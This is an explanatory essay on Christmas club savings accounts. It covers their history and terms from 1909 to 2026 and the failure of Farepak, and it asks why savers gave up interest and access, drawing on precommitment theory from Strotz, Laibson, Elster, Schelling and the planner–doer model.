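# The Christmas club puzzle: why people accepted low or no interest to lock away their own savings

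## What Christmas clubs offered and why joining looked irrational

A Christmas club is a savings account that takes small regular deposits for most of a year and pays them out shortly before Christmas. An American bank opened the first in 1909, and in 1984 about 23 million people belonged to one. Many clubs restricted withdrawals before the payout date, and in the mid-twentieth century many paid no interest. An ordinary savings account could have paid interest on the same deposits and allowed withdrawals at almost any time.

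The clubs interest economists and philosophers because they are hard to explain under the standard theory of rational choice, in which nobody gives up money to have fewer options. Members may have wanted fewer options, though, because they expected to spend the money if they could reach it. Theorists call this precommitment, or self-binding, which means acting now to remove or penalise a choice that one expects to make later but does not want to make. How strongly the clubs support this explanation depends on how much interest they paid, how strictly they limited withdrawals, and whether members had simpler reasons for joining.

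### From a shoe factory in Carlisle to the accounts of 2026

Merkel Landis, treasurer of the Carlisle Trust Company in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, usually gets the credit for the first Christmas club. He described its origin in a memoir reprinted in *The Dickinson Alumnus* (1935), a college magazine. As *The Topless Bathing Suit Revisited*, an essay on the county's history, retells it, three men from a local shoe factory came to his office in December 1909 wanting a joint account for money they would collect each week from their fellow workers. Each worker might put in one cent the first week, two cents the second, and so on for fifty weeks, and would get the money back with interest just before Christmas.

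Landis saw that other customers might want the same thing. The bank printed booklets of fifty coupons and advertised the club in the local paper on 18 December 1909, offering 3% interest. The advertisement included the penny schedule as an example, in which a member paid one cent the first week and a cent more each week, for a total of $12.75 after fifty weeks. *Christmas Club Accounts Have Lost the Magic*, in the Los Angeles Times, instead describes the club as starting in 1910 as a programme for Indian schoolchildren in Carlisle, but the dated advertisement, which mentions a request from "a number of our savings depositors", fits Landis's version better. According to the financial firm AGFinancial, about 350 people joined and saved an average of $28 each, more than twice the total from the penny schedule.

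Other banks copied the idea quickly. Weekly View's *100 Years Ago This Week* (2016), drawing on a newspaper of the time, reports that the 1916 clubs in Indianapolis paid out $300,000, in sums from $12.50 to $250. It also reports that some of the city's poor were putting as little as one cent a week into a savings and loan association. By 1959, according to Dave Tabler's *Savings Clubs*, a history centred on Delaware, the clubs had 13 million members nationally, who received nearly $1.4 billion, or about $108 each. In 1984 the total reached an estimated $6 billion.

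The clubs later shrank as credit cards let people buy presents first and pay later, and large banks disliked paying tellers to process deposits of a few dollars. Frank Mosher said in the Los Angeles Times' *Christmas Club Savings Plans Are Here to Stay* that his company had once printed 8 to 10 million coupon books a year, but about 2 million by 1996. Clubs survive at small banks and credit unions. One of the stricter ones is Cambrian Credit Union's *Christmas Regular Saver* (2025), a Welsh account for the 2026 season. Members pay in from 1 January, and the credit union locks their savings until 1 October, when it releases the whole balance. Anyone who saves at least £2.50 a week or £10 a month enters a draw for £500.

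### What the clubs paid and how firmly they held the money

Christmas clubs paid interest in some decades but not others, though writers often describe them as accounts without interest. Carlisle paid 3%. Many banks later stopped paying interest, though it is hard to say exactly when. According to the local history site Milfordhistory.online, a member in New Hampshire in the 1950s and 1960s who put in $10 a week got back $500, which is fifty payments without interest. In Delaware, no commercial bank paid interest on its club until one announced in 1967 that it would pay 4% the following year.

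The clearest official statement that the clubs paid no interest is in Robertson (1970), *Interest on deposits*, a memorandum by a Federal Reserve governor. It includes a draft reply to Congressman Benjamin Rosenthal, who in December 1969 had urged regulators to make banks disclose in their advertising whether their clubs paid interest, and had asked about a law forcing them to pay it. The draft takes it for granted that the accounts "do not bear interest". Robertson opposed such a law because banks might respond by dropping a service that the public evidently wanted. Mental Floss' *Why Did Banks Invent the Christmas Club?* (2026) reports that the economists Hersh Shefrin and Richard Thaler noted in a 1978 working paper that the clubs had for years paid no interest. By 1980, when the economist Thomas Schelling wrote about them, some clubs paid interest, though sometimes less than ordinary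 savings earned.

Zero-interest clubs were common in the 1950s and 1960s but had become a minority by the late 1980s. In 1987, John Guinan, president of a company that supplied clubs with coupon books, told the Los Angeles Times that 20% of institutions paid no interest on club accounts. The rest usually paid the same rate as a passbook account, then the ordinary savings account.

In some places, Christmas clubs paid more than ordinary savings accounts. A provision in the Maryland State Archives' *Session Laws, 1980* (1980) required savings and loan associations to pay at least 3% on "Christmas" accounts that ran for a year or less, and a similar floor covered interest-bearing Christmas accounts at banks. The floor became a burden when ordinary rates fell far below 3%. One Maryland bank in the Washington Examiner's *Holiday accounts still a sentimental favorite* (2006) paid 0.45% on passbook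 savings and 1% on its holiday account, which avoided the 3% rule by allowing emergency withdrawals and having no fixed term.

Other banks replace interest with a bonus, which they pay only to members who make every deposit. At Richwood Bank in the United States, the bonus for making all fifty weekly deposits equals one more deposit, or about 4% a year in simple interest.

Withdrawal rules varied as much as the rates. *Saving for the Holidays the Old Fashioned Way*, a Library of Congress article by Weinstein, describes accounts from which members cannot take money before a set date. But many clubs in 1987 had no penalty for early withdrawal. Mellon Bank in Pittsburgh charged $6 for closing the account early, and $4 to members who had made fewer than five of their ten payments by October. In 2002 a credit union in Memphis charged $5 for each early withdrawal, according to The Christian Science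 Monitor's *Christmas clubs hang on*. Economists call money illiquid when it is hard or costly to turn into spendable cash before a set date, and the clubs ranged from fully illiquid to barely so.

Someone who joined a club in 1987 that paid the passbook rate and charged nothing for withdrawals gave up nothing. The puzzle is only why people joined clubs that paid less than an ordinary savings account, restricted withdrawals, or both.

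### The dominance argument

Suppose a bank pays 5% interest on an ordinary savings account and none on a Christmas club. A customer who wants $500 in December can deposit $10 a week in either. The club returns $500, while the ordinary account returns $500 plus interest and lets the customer withdraw money in July if the car needs repairs. The ordinary account also allows any pattern of deposits and December withdrawal that the club does.

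The club is therefore a dominated option, meaning that it is no better than an ordinary account in any respect and worse in at least one. This is a stronger criticism than calling the club a poor investment, because it assumes nothing about the customer's tastes, such as how much they care about next year compared with this one. Any customer, patient or impatient, does at least as well with the ordinary account.

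The dominance argument also assumes that customers who plan to leave their money alone until December will do so, and that customers care only about how much they get, when they get it and whether they can reach it sooner. The Souhegan National, a New Hampshire bank, made fun of the first assumption in an advertisement for its Christmas club. The advertisement began "Once upon a time" and told of a man who didn't need a Christmas club because he put his money in a piggy bank every week and it was still there at Christmas.

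### The price of the lock

How much did members give up? With equal weekly deposits over fifty weeks, the first deposit would have earned interest for fifty weeks and the last for one week, an average of 25.5 weeks. At 5% simple interest, the sum that a member of a zero-interest club lost on $500 was

$500 × 0.05 × (25.5 ÷ 52) ≈ $12.26.

Even that is high for the 1960s. In 1969 federal rules limited interest on small time deposits, which paid savers for committing money for a fixed period, to 5% or less, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (1970). At 3% interest, the average Carlisle member, with $28, would have lost about 41 cents. A member on the penny schedule would have lost 13 cents, since most of the deposits came late in the year.

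Joining cost a saver twelve dollars over fifty weeks, or about 25 cents a week. Any motive worth that much to the saver is enough to explain joining, even a mild liking for the cashier. The fact that millions joined is therefore weak evidence that they strongly wanted to lock their money away.

Lost interest was only part of the cost. A member who could not withdraw $300 in August and had to borrow instead might have paid more for the loan than they lost in interest on the club account over the year. This risk hardly mattered to households with other savings. But the clubs were strongest among working-class savers, many of whom probably had little else to fall back on. For them, borrowing may have cost more than the lost interest, though nobody seems to have measured this.

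### Gifts, routines and Christmas money

Rosenthal's complaint suggested one explanation, that members did not know they were earning nothing. Robertson replied that the high rate of repeat membership suggested otherwise, since people who cared about interest would have asked. His inference is reasonable but not conclusive, and later savers' experiences support it. A New Jersey member identified as "Mary" in The Christian Science Monitor knew that she made no money on the account. Susie Takata, a legal secretary in Los Angeles, did not know her rate and was not bothered by it.

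Free gifts could have made up for much of the lost interest. Banks gave club members stuffed animals, folding umbrellas and, at one Massachusetts bank, a Christmas pot holder. In 1970 federal regulators proposed limiting gifts to $5 on deposits under $5,000. A $5 gift would have offset the interest lost, at 5%, on a club balance of about $200, nearly twice the national average of 1959. But the proposed rule covered gifts to depositors in general, so a bank could give the same umbrella to someone opening an ordinary account, who would also earn interest.

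Convenience is a better explanation, at least for the later clubs. In 1987 Ken McEldowney, director of the San Francisco group Consumer Action, said that Christmas clubs were probably the only savings accounts left that did not require $100 to open and a balance of several hundred dollars to avoid a service charge. Where that was true, the argument that an ordinary account was always better fails, because it could cost a small saver more in charges than it paid in interest. This applies to the banks of the 1980s, though, when most clubs already paid interest.

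Some members liked the routine of going to the bank, having the coupon torn out and staying for a cup of coffee, even though automatic transfers took less effort. Bank of America replaced its clubs' coupon books with automatic transfers in 1984, and membership fell from 239,000 to 183,000 in 1985. Clubs were losing members everywhere by then, so the change may not explain the whole drop, but Guinan also found that more people gave up when the books disappeared.

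Robertson also favoured routine as the explanation, and the clubs had many loyal members. American Banker's *Holiday Clubs* describes Catherine Anselmi, a customer of a Baltimore savings bank for 25 years, who put $50 into the club every two weeks and began again as soon as the annual cheque arrived. Habit can explain why such a person stays, but not why several hundred people opened accounts when a Delaware bank launched its club in 1912, or why the habit had to form around a club when a weekly deposit in an ordinary account would have done. A Delaware banker, R. Abbott Sinskey, came closer when he said that people who would never open a regular savings account paid into the club "almost as though they were repaying a loan". The coupon book gave them something like a debt to meet. Mrs Anselmi's son kept putting off joining, telling her "Next week, next week", though she talked her daughter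 and daughter-in-law into it.

The sociologist Viviana Zelizer offers a different account. Economists generally treat money as fungible, so that any dollar can replace any other. Zelizer (1989), in *The Social Meaning of Money*, argued instead that people sort money by where it came from and what it is for, and treat each kind differently. She developed the case in a later book of the same name, which counts Christmas club accounts among these earmarked monies, along with pin money and gift certificates. Morduch (2015), in *Economics and the Social Meaning of Money*, gives the example of charity, which people handle differently from gambling winnings or wages. On this view, a club member is buying a kind of money that an ordinary account does not supply. At Bank of America, a third of the members who took cheques had them made out to someone else, so the cheque itself was the present.

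Mary's reasons fit Zelizer's account well. Consumer experts recommended keeping a regular account and mentally setting aside part of it for the holidays. "But that is no fun," Mary answered. To her, the club savings were "money set aside for Christmas. Period."

Earmarking explains the account's name better than its terms. A second passbook with "Christmas" on the cover would carry the same meaning, pay interest and allow withdrawals all year. Members also did not spend all the money on Christmas. A 1950 study by Sinskey's bank found that they put 40% of their club savings into regular savings accounts. Moreover, a label protects money only if its owner respects it when tempted, and if that takes effort, earmarking is partly a method of self-control. Thaler and Shefrin explore that possibility in their work on mental accounts, the separate budgets that people keep in their heads.

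Some savers may have wanted to protect their money from other people. In *The Domestic Production of Monies*, Zelizer studied how American households divided and controlled their money between the 1870s and the 1930s, when husbands' and wives' earnings often counted as different funds. A wife with a club account could keep her coins out of the housekeeping money, and if her husband or brother wanted a loan, she could truthfully say that she couldn't withdraw the money until December. Unlike gifts or routine, this gives even someone with perfect self-control a reason to want the lock itself. Women made up 72% of club members in 1987, which is consistent with this explanation but could also be because women did most of the Christmas shopping. The members reporters interviewed gave other reasons for joining.

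### Farepak and the savers' own reasons

British savers accepted worse terms than any American club offered. Companies such as Farepak took small payments through the year, often through local agents, and delivered hampers of food or shopping vouchers at Christmas. The companies paid no interest, and the money had none of the protection of a bank deposit. Farepak failed in October 2006. Reuters' *Farepak victims fall into 'cycle of debt'* reports that more than 122,000 people, many of them low-paid women, lodged claims totalling £38 million, an average of about £310 each. A year after the failure, the liquidators expected to return 5p in the pound.

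So safety cannot be why people chose a hamper company over a bank. It also explains little about the American clubs, since the same bank usually held both kinds of account. In *The real Farepak scandal*, the financial journalist Merryn Somerset Webb was shocked that anyone still used such schemes and blamed firms for "exploiting the financially ignorant". The Office of Fair Trading later ran a campaign on saving for Christmas. Only 12% of participants "knew a lot" about the ways to do it before the training, compared with 61% a year later, according to the Money and Pensions Service's *Office of Fair Trading's 'Save Xmas Campaign'*. These figures don't show whether people who learned more moved their money to a bank.

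The government asked Brian Pomeroy, chairman of its Financial Inclusion Taskforce, to find out why people used hamper schemes when they could have used mainstream financial services. His review, published in March 2007, found that the schemes served as many as 700,000 families and that low-income households particularly valued them (HM Treasury, *Brian Pomeroy publishes review of Christmas hamper schemes*, 2007). Pomeroy described the schemes as a convenient and disciplined way to save that had helped to keep people out of debt. The review called for firms to protect customers' payments and for the Post Office and credit unions to compete for the business, but it did not tell families to stop using the schemes. A general legal duty to protect the money in such schemes took effect only on 1 January 2026.

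Part of the appeal was social. To those who asked why Farepak's customers had not just used a bank, Community Care replied that savers knew their agents and that the clubs were "part of the glue binding a community together". The alternative to a club was also often informal saving rather than a savings account. *Saving in lower-income households*, a British review of the evidence, found that people on low incomes relied heavily on informal methods such as saving stamps and cash kept at home. Cash at home earns no interest either, so people who would otherwise have saved that way lost no interest by joining a club. One of the main differences was that they could easily get at cash kept at home.

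Several savers named that difference as their reason. Takata called her club account "money I don't see and can't touch, so I won't spend it", and had her deposits made automatically so the money never passed through her hands. A reader of the Library of Congress article remembered keeping a club account for years to avoid spending everything. These are a handful of people, and banks had long advertised the clubs in much the same terms, promising to "make savers out of spenders", so their remarks are not evidence of how common the motive was. But some members did count the loss of access as a benefit, which explanations based on gifts or habit would not predict. Schelling would describe such members as using the bank to protect them from themselves.

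Nadine Stevens said she had been a Farepak customer out of tradition and habit. After Farepak collapsed, she moved to Park Group, the largest British hamper firm, and saved about £300 with it. She accepted that another company could collapse too, but said she thought she would spend the money if she put it in a bank account.

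## How binding oneself can be rational

Economists had a theory for savers like Stevens half a century before Farepak failed. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether people who make the best plan for their future spending will still follow it when the time comes, even if nothing unexpected happens to their income or tastes. He concluded that they generally won't, and that people who know this about themselves may sensibly pay to limit their later choices. His evidence included "savings plans such as insurance policies and Christmas Clubs", which he thought were often hard to justify given their low returns. It also included his own choice to receive his salary over twelve months rather than nine, giving up interest he could have used.

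### When a plan survives the passage of time

Strotz imagined a person with a fixed stock of money to spend over some period. The person weights the enjoyment at each future date by how far away it is, and plans spending to make the weighted total as large as possible. As time passes, each date comes closer and its weight changes, so a person who works out the plan again may get a different answer.

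The plan stays the same only if the weights shrink by the same proportion with each additional year into the future, so that enjoyment *t* years away has the weight *k*<sup>*t*</sup>, where *k* is a constant. Someone with these weights who decides in 1956 how to divide money between 1957 and 1958 would choose the same division in 1957. Strotz called this the harmony case.

A person can be very impatient and still keep to a plan. Someone for whom each year counts half as much as the one before never changes their mind, so they have no reason to lock away their savings. People change their plans when the weight they give to future years falls steeply at first and more gently later. Strotz supposed that most people start life weighting the future this way. Economists now call this present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate.

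He also distinguished how far away a date is from which date it is. He might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it was his birthday, and that preference would not change as the day approached. Likewise, a saver who thinks all year that money is better spent at Christmas than in July can leave it in an ordinary account.

According to Strotz, people who foresee a reversal can use either precommitment or consistent planning, which means ruling out any plan they would not carry out and choosing the best of the rest. He called people who do neither spendthrifts, and expected to find more of them among the poor. His evidence for that was thin, and the sociologists he cited blamed the anxiety that comes with low and irregular incomes. A working-class saver who joined a club to keep from spending the money was not a spendthrift in his sense, since she had foreseen the problem.

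### What a saver would pay for a lock

Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) gave the idea the form that became standard in behavioural economics. Immediate enjoyment counts in full, while all later enjoyment is multiplied by a number β between 0 and 1, and by a further factor δ for each period of delay, so the weights are 1, βδ, βδ² and so on. To keep the arithmetic simple, let β be 0.7 and δ be 1.

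Suppose a sum of money would bring a saver 100 units of enjoyment if she spent it in July and 120 if she spent it in December, and that she values any future enjoyment at 70 percent of its full amount. In January both dates are in the future, so she compares 70 with 84 and wants to wait. In July only the December enjoyment is discounted, so she compares 100 with 84 and spends the money, although nothing but the date has changed.

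A sophisticated saver, who foresees this, will pay for a lock. If enjoyment is proportional to money, she would give up as much as a sixth of the December sum. That would reduce December's enjoyment from 120 to 100, which she counts in January as 70, the same as she expects without the lock. A sixth of $500 is about $83, far more than the roughly $12 in interest that a member of a zero-interest club gave up at 5%. A naive saver, who doesn't foresee the reversal, would pay nothing because she expects to wait anyway. She would accept the dominance argument against the club, then spend the money in July.

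The most she would pay, a sixth, does not depend on the exact strength of her bias. Any β below about 0.83 leads to the same reversal, and the limit then depends only on how much better it is for her to spend the money in December than in July. A person who pays a lot to lock away savings may therefore have only a moderate bias but a great deal to lose from it.

Consistent planning can reduce saving when the saver has no lock. Suppose she could also spend the money in January, for an enjoyment of 80. With a lock she saves it, because saving is worth 84 to her now. Without one, she foresees that she will spend the money in July, which is worth only 70 to her now, so she spends it at once.

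The clubs were limited to holding money that members had already paid in. In this example, if January spending brought her 100 instead of 80, she would not make the deposit. Laibson's model excludes contracts that force people to save, partly because American courts generally refuse to enforce penalties for breaking them. A club therefore had to collect deposits when spending was not too tempting. Members may have found it easier to give up a few dollars in an ordinary week than several hundred in July.

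A delay on withdrawals can be enough to lock up savings. In Laibson's model the saver can sell an illiquid asset at any time, but must start the sale one period before she receives the money. Suppose a club required a month's notice. In July the saver could ask for her money only for August. If August spending would also bring 100, she would compare 70 for spending in August with 84 for waiting, and leave the money in the club. By this standard many assets work as locks. Laibson noted that American households held $28.5 trillion in domestic assets in 1994, and that more than two-thirds of it was illiquid, including pensions and houses. But people also buy houses to live in, so the figure is weak evidence of how many of them wanted a lock.

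The theory also suggests why a bank could pay less interest on a club account. Savers without present bias want extra interest for losing access to their money, and banks that must keep reserves against withdrawals are willing to pay it. In *Behavioral Banking*, Laureti and Szafarz modelled a bank that also has depositors who value illiquidity as a way to discipline themselves. A bank has less reason to compensate customers for illiquidity the more they value it.

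### Borrowing around the lock

A saver who can't touch her club account in July may still have a credit card. At 18% a year, borrowing for five months costs 7.5%. She could borrow about 93% of her club balance in July and repay the loan in December with the whole payout. That gives her 93 in July, which she prefers to 84. Seen from January, it is worth only 65, less than the 70 she would have had without the club. The lock makes her worse off because she still spends in July and also pays interest.

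Only very expensive credit would prevent this. In the example, she borrows unless the loan costs more than about 19% over the five months, or roughly 46% a year. A lock works better for people whom lenders turn away, or who dislike debt more than the example assumes.

Harvard Magazine's *Purse Strings of the Heart* describes a similar combination in American households. At the time, they owed an average of $4,600 on credit cards, often at 18% or more, while many of the same people held investments earning well under 10%. The traditional economic model predicted a debt of $900, and Laibson's predicted $3,408. People with present bias may lock up some of their wealth long term and still borrow to spend now.

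Laibson suggested that financial innovation had contributed to the decline in American saving by making wealth easier to reach, and that consumers could have "too much" liquidity. Credit cards drew many people away from the clubs, and may also have made the clubs less effective for those who stayed, because members could borrow while their savings were locked away. The clubs peaked before most households had credit cards.

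### Keeping to the plan without a lock

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen argued that a rational person can be resolute, which means carrying out a plan because she adopted it, even if she would otherwise now prefer something else. The philosopher David Gauthier defended a similar view. Part of their case is practical. A resolute saver has her money in December without giving up interest or access, while a sophisticated saver who isn't resolute must either give up one or both to lock the money away or end up spending it in July.

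Strotz had already argued the opposite, that it is not rational to follow a plan just because it was the best one at an earlier date. In July the saver compares 100 with 84, and remembering her plan changes neither number. McClennen would answer that a person who judges each choice separately ends up with less than one who judges whole plans. They disagree about which way of judging rationality requires, and the fact that resolute people do better does not settle it. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* concludes that some benefits of self-control may be out of reach without restraint, but a saver can accept that and still doubt that she will have the restraint in July.

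The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (2012) that people resist temptation by treating a choice as one of a series. This gives the saver a reason to wait that she could accept even in July. Suppose she believes that whatever she does this July she will also do in the next two years. Spending each time is worth 100 + 70 + 70 = 240 to her now, and waiting each time is worth 84 + 84 + 84 = 252, so she waits. Spending this year and waiting in the other two would be worth more, 268, so the method works only if she believes that one lapse will lead to others.

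Ainslie uses a smooth curve, the hyperbola, instead of Laibson's single drop. He thought economists had chosen the single drop for mathematical convenience. With a hyperbola, distant rewards keep more of their value. In his example, four rewards of 10, spaced ten time units apart and starting ten units from now, are worth 2.15 in total, compared with 1.11 under a constant discount rate that gives the first reward the same value.

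Two experiments he reviewed support the idea. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello gave students five choices between a smaller, earlier sum of money and a larger, later one. Many more students chose the larger sums when they had to make all five choices at once than when they made them one at a time, and the same happened with slices of pizza. Ainslie and John Monterosso found a similar effect in rats choosing between amounts of sugar water, and culture can't explain the rats' behavior. But the students who made all their choices at once could not change their minds later, so the experimenters had in effect bound them. That part of the study shows that grouping choices makes people more patient, but not how well people can group choices on their own.

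Some people can surely leave their savings alone without a club. A saver who has spent her Christmas money three summers in a row has good evidence that she isn't one of them, so it is reasonable for her to join, whether or not a more rational person would need to.

### Elster's conditions for binding oneself

The social theorist Jon Elster examined this kind of second-best reasoning in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. In Elster's view, a fully rational man would not have needed the rope, but Ulysses knew his weakness and achieved indirectly what such a man could have achieved directly. Elster called this imperfect rationality and set out five conditions for an act to count as binding oneself. He illustrated them with cases such as a smoker trying to quit, but they can also be applied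 to a club account.

To bind herself, a person must act now to make a later choice more likely. A member who joins a Christmas club so that she will still have the money in December is binding herself, but one who joins for the free umbrella is not, even if the bank holds her money just as firmly.

To count as binding oneself, an act must also remove at least one option the person had before. Joining a club that refuses withdrawals until December meets this condition. So does joining one that charges a fee for early withdrawal, because the member can no longer withdraw early without paying. Many clubs in 1987 had no penalty, so joining them did not meet the condition unless members lost something else by withdrawing early, such as a bonus.

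Elster also required the decision to set up some causal process in the outside world. This rules out merely resolving to be good or mentally setting aside part of an ordinary account, but a contract with a bank qualifies. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that many familiar examples depend on another person's judgement. A friend who holds a drinker's car keys has to decide whether to give them back. Similarly, if a bank allows emergency withdrawals, a clerk may have to decide what counts as an emergency. That discretion makes the commitment less predictable, though it may also make it more useful.

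Binding oneself must be easier than resisting the temptation would have been. Signing up in January takes little effort, and each deposit is small compared with the sum that would be within reach by July. Finally, the person must do something to enter the arrangement, not just stay in it. Elster's reason was that people who prefer to stay in an arrangement might never have chosen to enter it. The clubs fit this condition well, because they paid out every year and a member such as Mrs Anselmi had to sign up again. An account that renewed automatically would be weaker evidence that its owner wanted the money locked away.

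Elster returned to the subject in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he separated people's reasons for binding themselves from the devices they use. *Ulysses Revisited*, the book's first chapter, lists passion, changing preferences and two kinds of inconsistency over time as reasons. The devices include removing an option, attaching a penalty to it and delaying it. Between them, the clubs used all three. Elster still treated these cases as exceptions, since most people would rather have more options than fewer.

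In 1979 Elster came close to treating constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves, but he later changed his mind. Elster (2000), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with the remark that people in politics "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others", which Elster thought too stark but nearer the truth. In households too, a wife who used a club account to keep her savings from her husband was binding him rather than herself.

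### Whose side the bank should take

In *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980), Schelling described Christmas saving as a way to protect savings from the depositor, the one threat that a bank cannot otherwise stop. Banks and insurers already deal with robbery and insolvency. For a Christmas account, he wrote, the bank "creates ceremonial barriers to protect your account from yourself", and people accept lower interest in return.

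Schelling thought that people sometimes behave as if they had two selves that take turns being in charge. As a boy he admired the explorer Admiral Byrd and decided to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. He made this decision at bedtime, when he was warm. When he woke up cold in the night, he was angry at himself and resolved to put the blanket back the next day, but at the next bedtime he was warm again and left it off.

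Schelling was not sure that discounting explained why people give in to temptation knowing that they will regret it tomorrow. They would need a discount rate of something like 100% an hour, which compounds to an absurd figure over a year. Laibson's formula avoids that problem because its factor of 0.7 applies only once. Schelling's other doubt is harder to answer. Someone who resolves in December to run three miles every morning may only have forgotten how unpleasant running is, rather than being unusually far-sighted. Similarly, a saver may find it easy in January to give up July's spending because she does not yet feel the need for it.

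Thinking of a person as two selves, one who plans ahead and one who is tempted later, doesn't show that the planner is wiser. Pelc (2026) writes in *Ulysses Unbound* that he asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Schelling found it easy to side against the gambler who loses his bankroll, but harder to side against people who starve themselves out of vanity when they occasionally give up and enjoy a good meal in company. He had no general rule for deciding which self to support.

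Strotz compared a person over time to "an infinity of individuals" and doubted that anyone could fully settle the ethics of favouring one over another. His partial rule was to trust people to divide money between future dates, as long as none of the dates was close. Mr Smith in 1956 could judge fairly between the Mr Smith of 1960 and the Mr Smith of 1970, because neither had the advantage of being present. Strotz worried more about people who bind themselves to pay later for something they enjoy now. A club member in January is choosing between July and December, so her position is closer to Mr Smith's, although Strotz wanted the earlier date to be a couple of years away and hers is only six months away.

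### Emergencies and the value of flexibility

A saver deciding in January has a clear disadvantage because she doesn't know what will happen by July. Strotz thought people don't bind themselves more often because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and because they will give something up to keep their options open.

Suppose that in one year out of ten the saver's car breaks down in July, and that using the money to repair it would be worth 200. Without a lock she spends the money every July, which is worth 110 on average. With a complete lock she always gets 120 in December, so the lock is better as long as breakdowns come less often than one year in five. A saver without present bias would never want the lock, since she would wait in normal years and pay for the repair in bad ones. Savers with present bias could limit the risk by locking up only their Christmas money,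 but not if that was all they had.

A penalty can work better than a complete lock. If the club kept a fifth of any early withdrawal, spending in a normal July would be worth 80, less than the 84 from waiting, while the repair would still be worth 160. The saver would withdraw the money only in an emergency, and her average would rise to 124.

The clubs' actual penalties were much smaller. A $5 fee, like the one in Memphis in 2002, takes less than 2% of a $300 balance. It would reduce July's enjoyment from 100 to about 98, and our saver would still spend the money. In this example, such a fee changes behaviour only for people whose β is between about 0.82 and 0.83. If small fees were enough to keep many more members than that from withdrawing, the cost itself was probably not the reason. They may have disliked asking a cashier for their savings, or admitting in July that they had given up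 on saving for Christmas.

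## The planner–doer model and what it says about the clubs

Embarrassment of that kind is a burden, though not a financial one, and Hersh Shefrin and Richard Thaler gave it a central place in an economic model of self-control. Their paper *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1977) called Christmas clubs a "real puzzle for economists". The model assumes that leaving money alone takes effort, so a person may reasonably pay to avoid some of that effort. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) counted the model among the contributions for which Thaler won that year's economics prize.

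### The planner's two tools

Thaler told one of the stories behind the model in his Nobel lecture, which Chicago Booth printed. As a graduate student, he put out a bowl of cashews before dinner, and his guests quickly ate half of it. He took the bowl to the pantry, and they thanked him. As economists, they then asked why losing an option had pleased them when they could have just stopped eating.

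Thaler and Shefrin (1981), in the journal version of *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, modelled a person as a small organisation. Each period of life has its own doer, who cares only about his satisfaction in that period, *Z*<sub>*t*</sub>. A single planner chooses spending across all periods to maximise a function of all the doers' satisfactions, *V*(*Z*<sub>1</sub>, *Z*<sub>2</sub>, …, *Z*<sub>*T*</sub>), within a lifetime budget. Left to himself, the current doer would spend all the money he could get, including anything he could borrow.

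Unlike Strotz's saver, the planner never changes her mind. Her difficulty is that July's doer controls the money in July.

The owner of a firm has a similar problem with an employee who spends the firm's money. She can give him a reason to spend less, or she can cap his spending. The planner has the same two tools. She can make the doer feel guilty, or exert willpower, so that he is content to spend less, but this also reduces his satisfaction, which she cares about too. Thaler compares guilt to a tax that takes some of the pleasure out of each bite. The planner can instead impose a rule that limits what the doer can spend. A rule saves effort but may be too rigid when something unexpected happens, so Thaler expects most people to use a mixture of the two.

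Some rules are enforced from outside, as when a bank refuses withdrawals until December. Others are habits, such as never borrowing for a holiday. A Christmas club is a rule, and a strict one stops the doer from spending the money in July without relying on guilt.

The doer who opens the account is harder to satisfy, because he gives up spending now and will get nothing from the payout. In Shefrin and Thaler's explanation, the banks' free gifts also served to win over this doer, who could enjoy them straight away. A bank could have spent the same $5 on interest, but that would have gone to December's doer, who needed no persuading. But an umbrella given when the account was opened can explain only the first deposit. The coupon and the cup of coffee at the bank were better suited to encouraging the other forty-nine, since customers got them every week.

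### Mental accounts

In the original model, all money was equally tempting to spend. Shefrin and Thaler (1988) changed this in *The Behavioral Life-Cycle Hypothesis* by dividing a household's wealth into three mental accounts: current income, current assets and future income. They assumed that people find current income the most tempting to spend and future income the least. A dollar of wages and a dollar of savings therefore affect spending differently, even when the household could easily exchange one for the other.

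They tested this by asking part-time MBA students how much of a $2,400 windfall they would spend within a year. The median student expected to spend half if it came as a bonus of $200 a month, a third if it came as a single bonus, and nothing if it was an inheritance worth $2,400 today but payable in five years. The questions were hypothetical, and a student who couldn't borrow against the inheritance would have had to wait for it anyway. The difference between the two bonuses is better evidence, because all the students would have had the money within the year.

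*Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models* (Shefrin, 2025) reports a more recent experiment with real money, in which Johannes Boehm, Etienne Fize and Xavier Jaravel gave people debit cards loaded with €300. Recipients spent about 23% of the windfall within four weeks, or 61% when any unspent balance expired after three weeks. If they had treated all money alike, they could have used the expiring card for groceries they were going to buy anyway and saved the cash, leaving their total spending much the same.

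Shefrin's 2025 version also gives each account an entry fee, a fixed loss of satisfaction from touching it. Someone who does touch the account tends to take out a large sum, since taking a dollar would hurt nearly as much. This is one explanation of how a $5 bank charge could protect a $300 balance. If members already felt that they shouldn't touch the Christmas money, the charge only had to add a little to a much larger loss of satisfaction.

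Mental accounts might also keep a member from borrowing to spend while her savings are locked away. Borrowing on a credit card means spending future income, which in the 1988 model is the money she is least tempted to spend. But Shefrin reports that 53% of American cardholders in one survey carried a balance from month to month, so this barrier fails for many people.

Mental accounts resemble Zelizer's earmarking, but their purpose is to save people the effort of deciding each time whether to spend. Modern households often try to limit their spending by labeling money without locking it away. According to Shefrin, about 55% set a holiday budget, and about 36% of those overspend it. So most budgeters keep to their limit without a bank's help, though most also set it in November or December, when they have little time left to break it.

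### The cost of holding back

Shefrin and Thaler's 1988 model also made willpower more costly the more money a person has within reach. In a simple version of the formula in Shefrin's 2025 chapter, satisfaction in a period is

ln(*c*) − *k*(*m* − *c*)²

where *c* is spending, *m* is the money within reach and *k* measures how hard the person finds it to hold back. The logarithm means that each extra dollar of spending adds less than the one before. The second term is the willpower cost. It is zero for someone who spends everything within reach, and holding back twice as much costs four times the effort.

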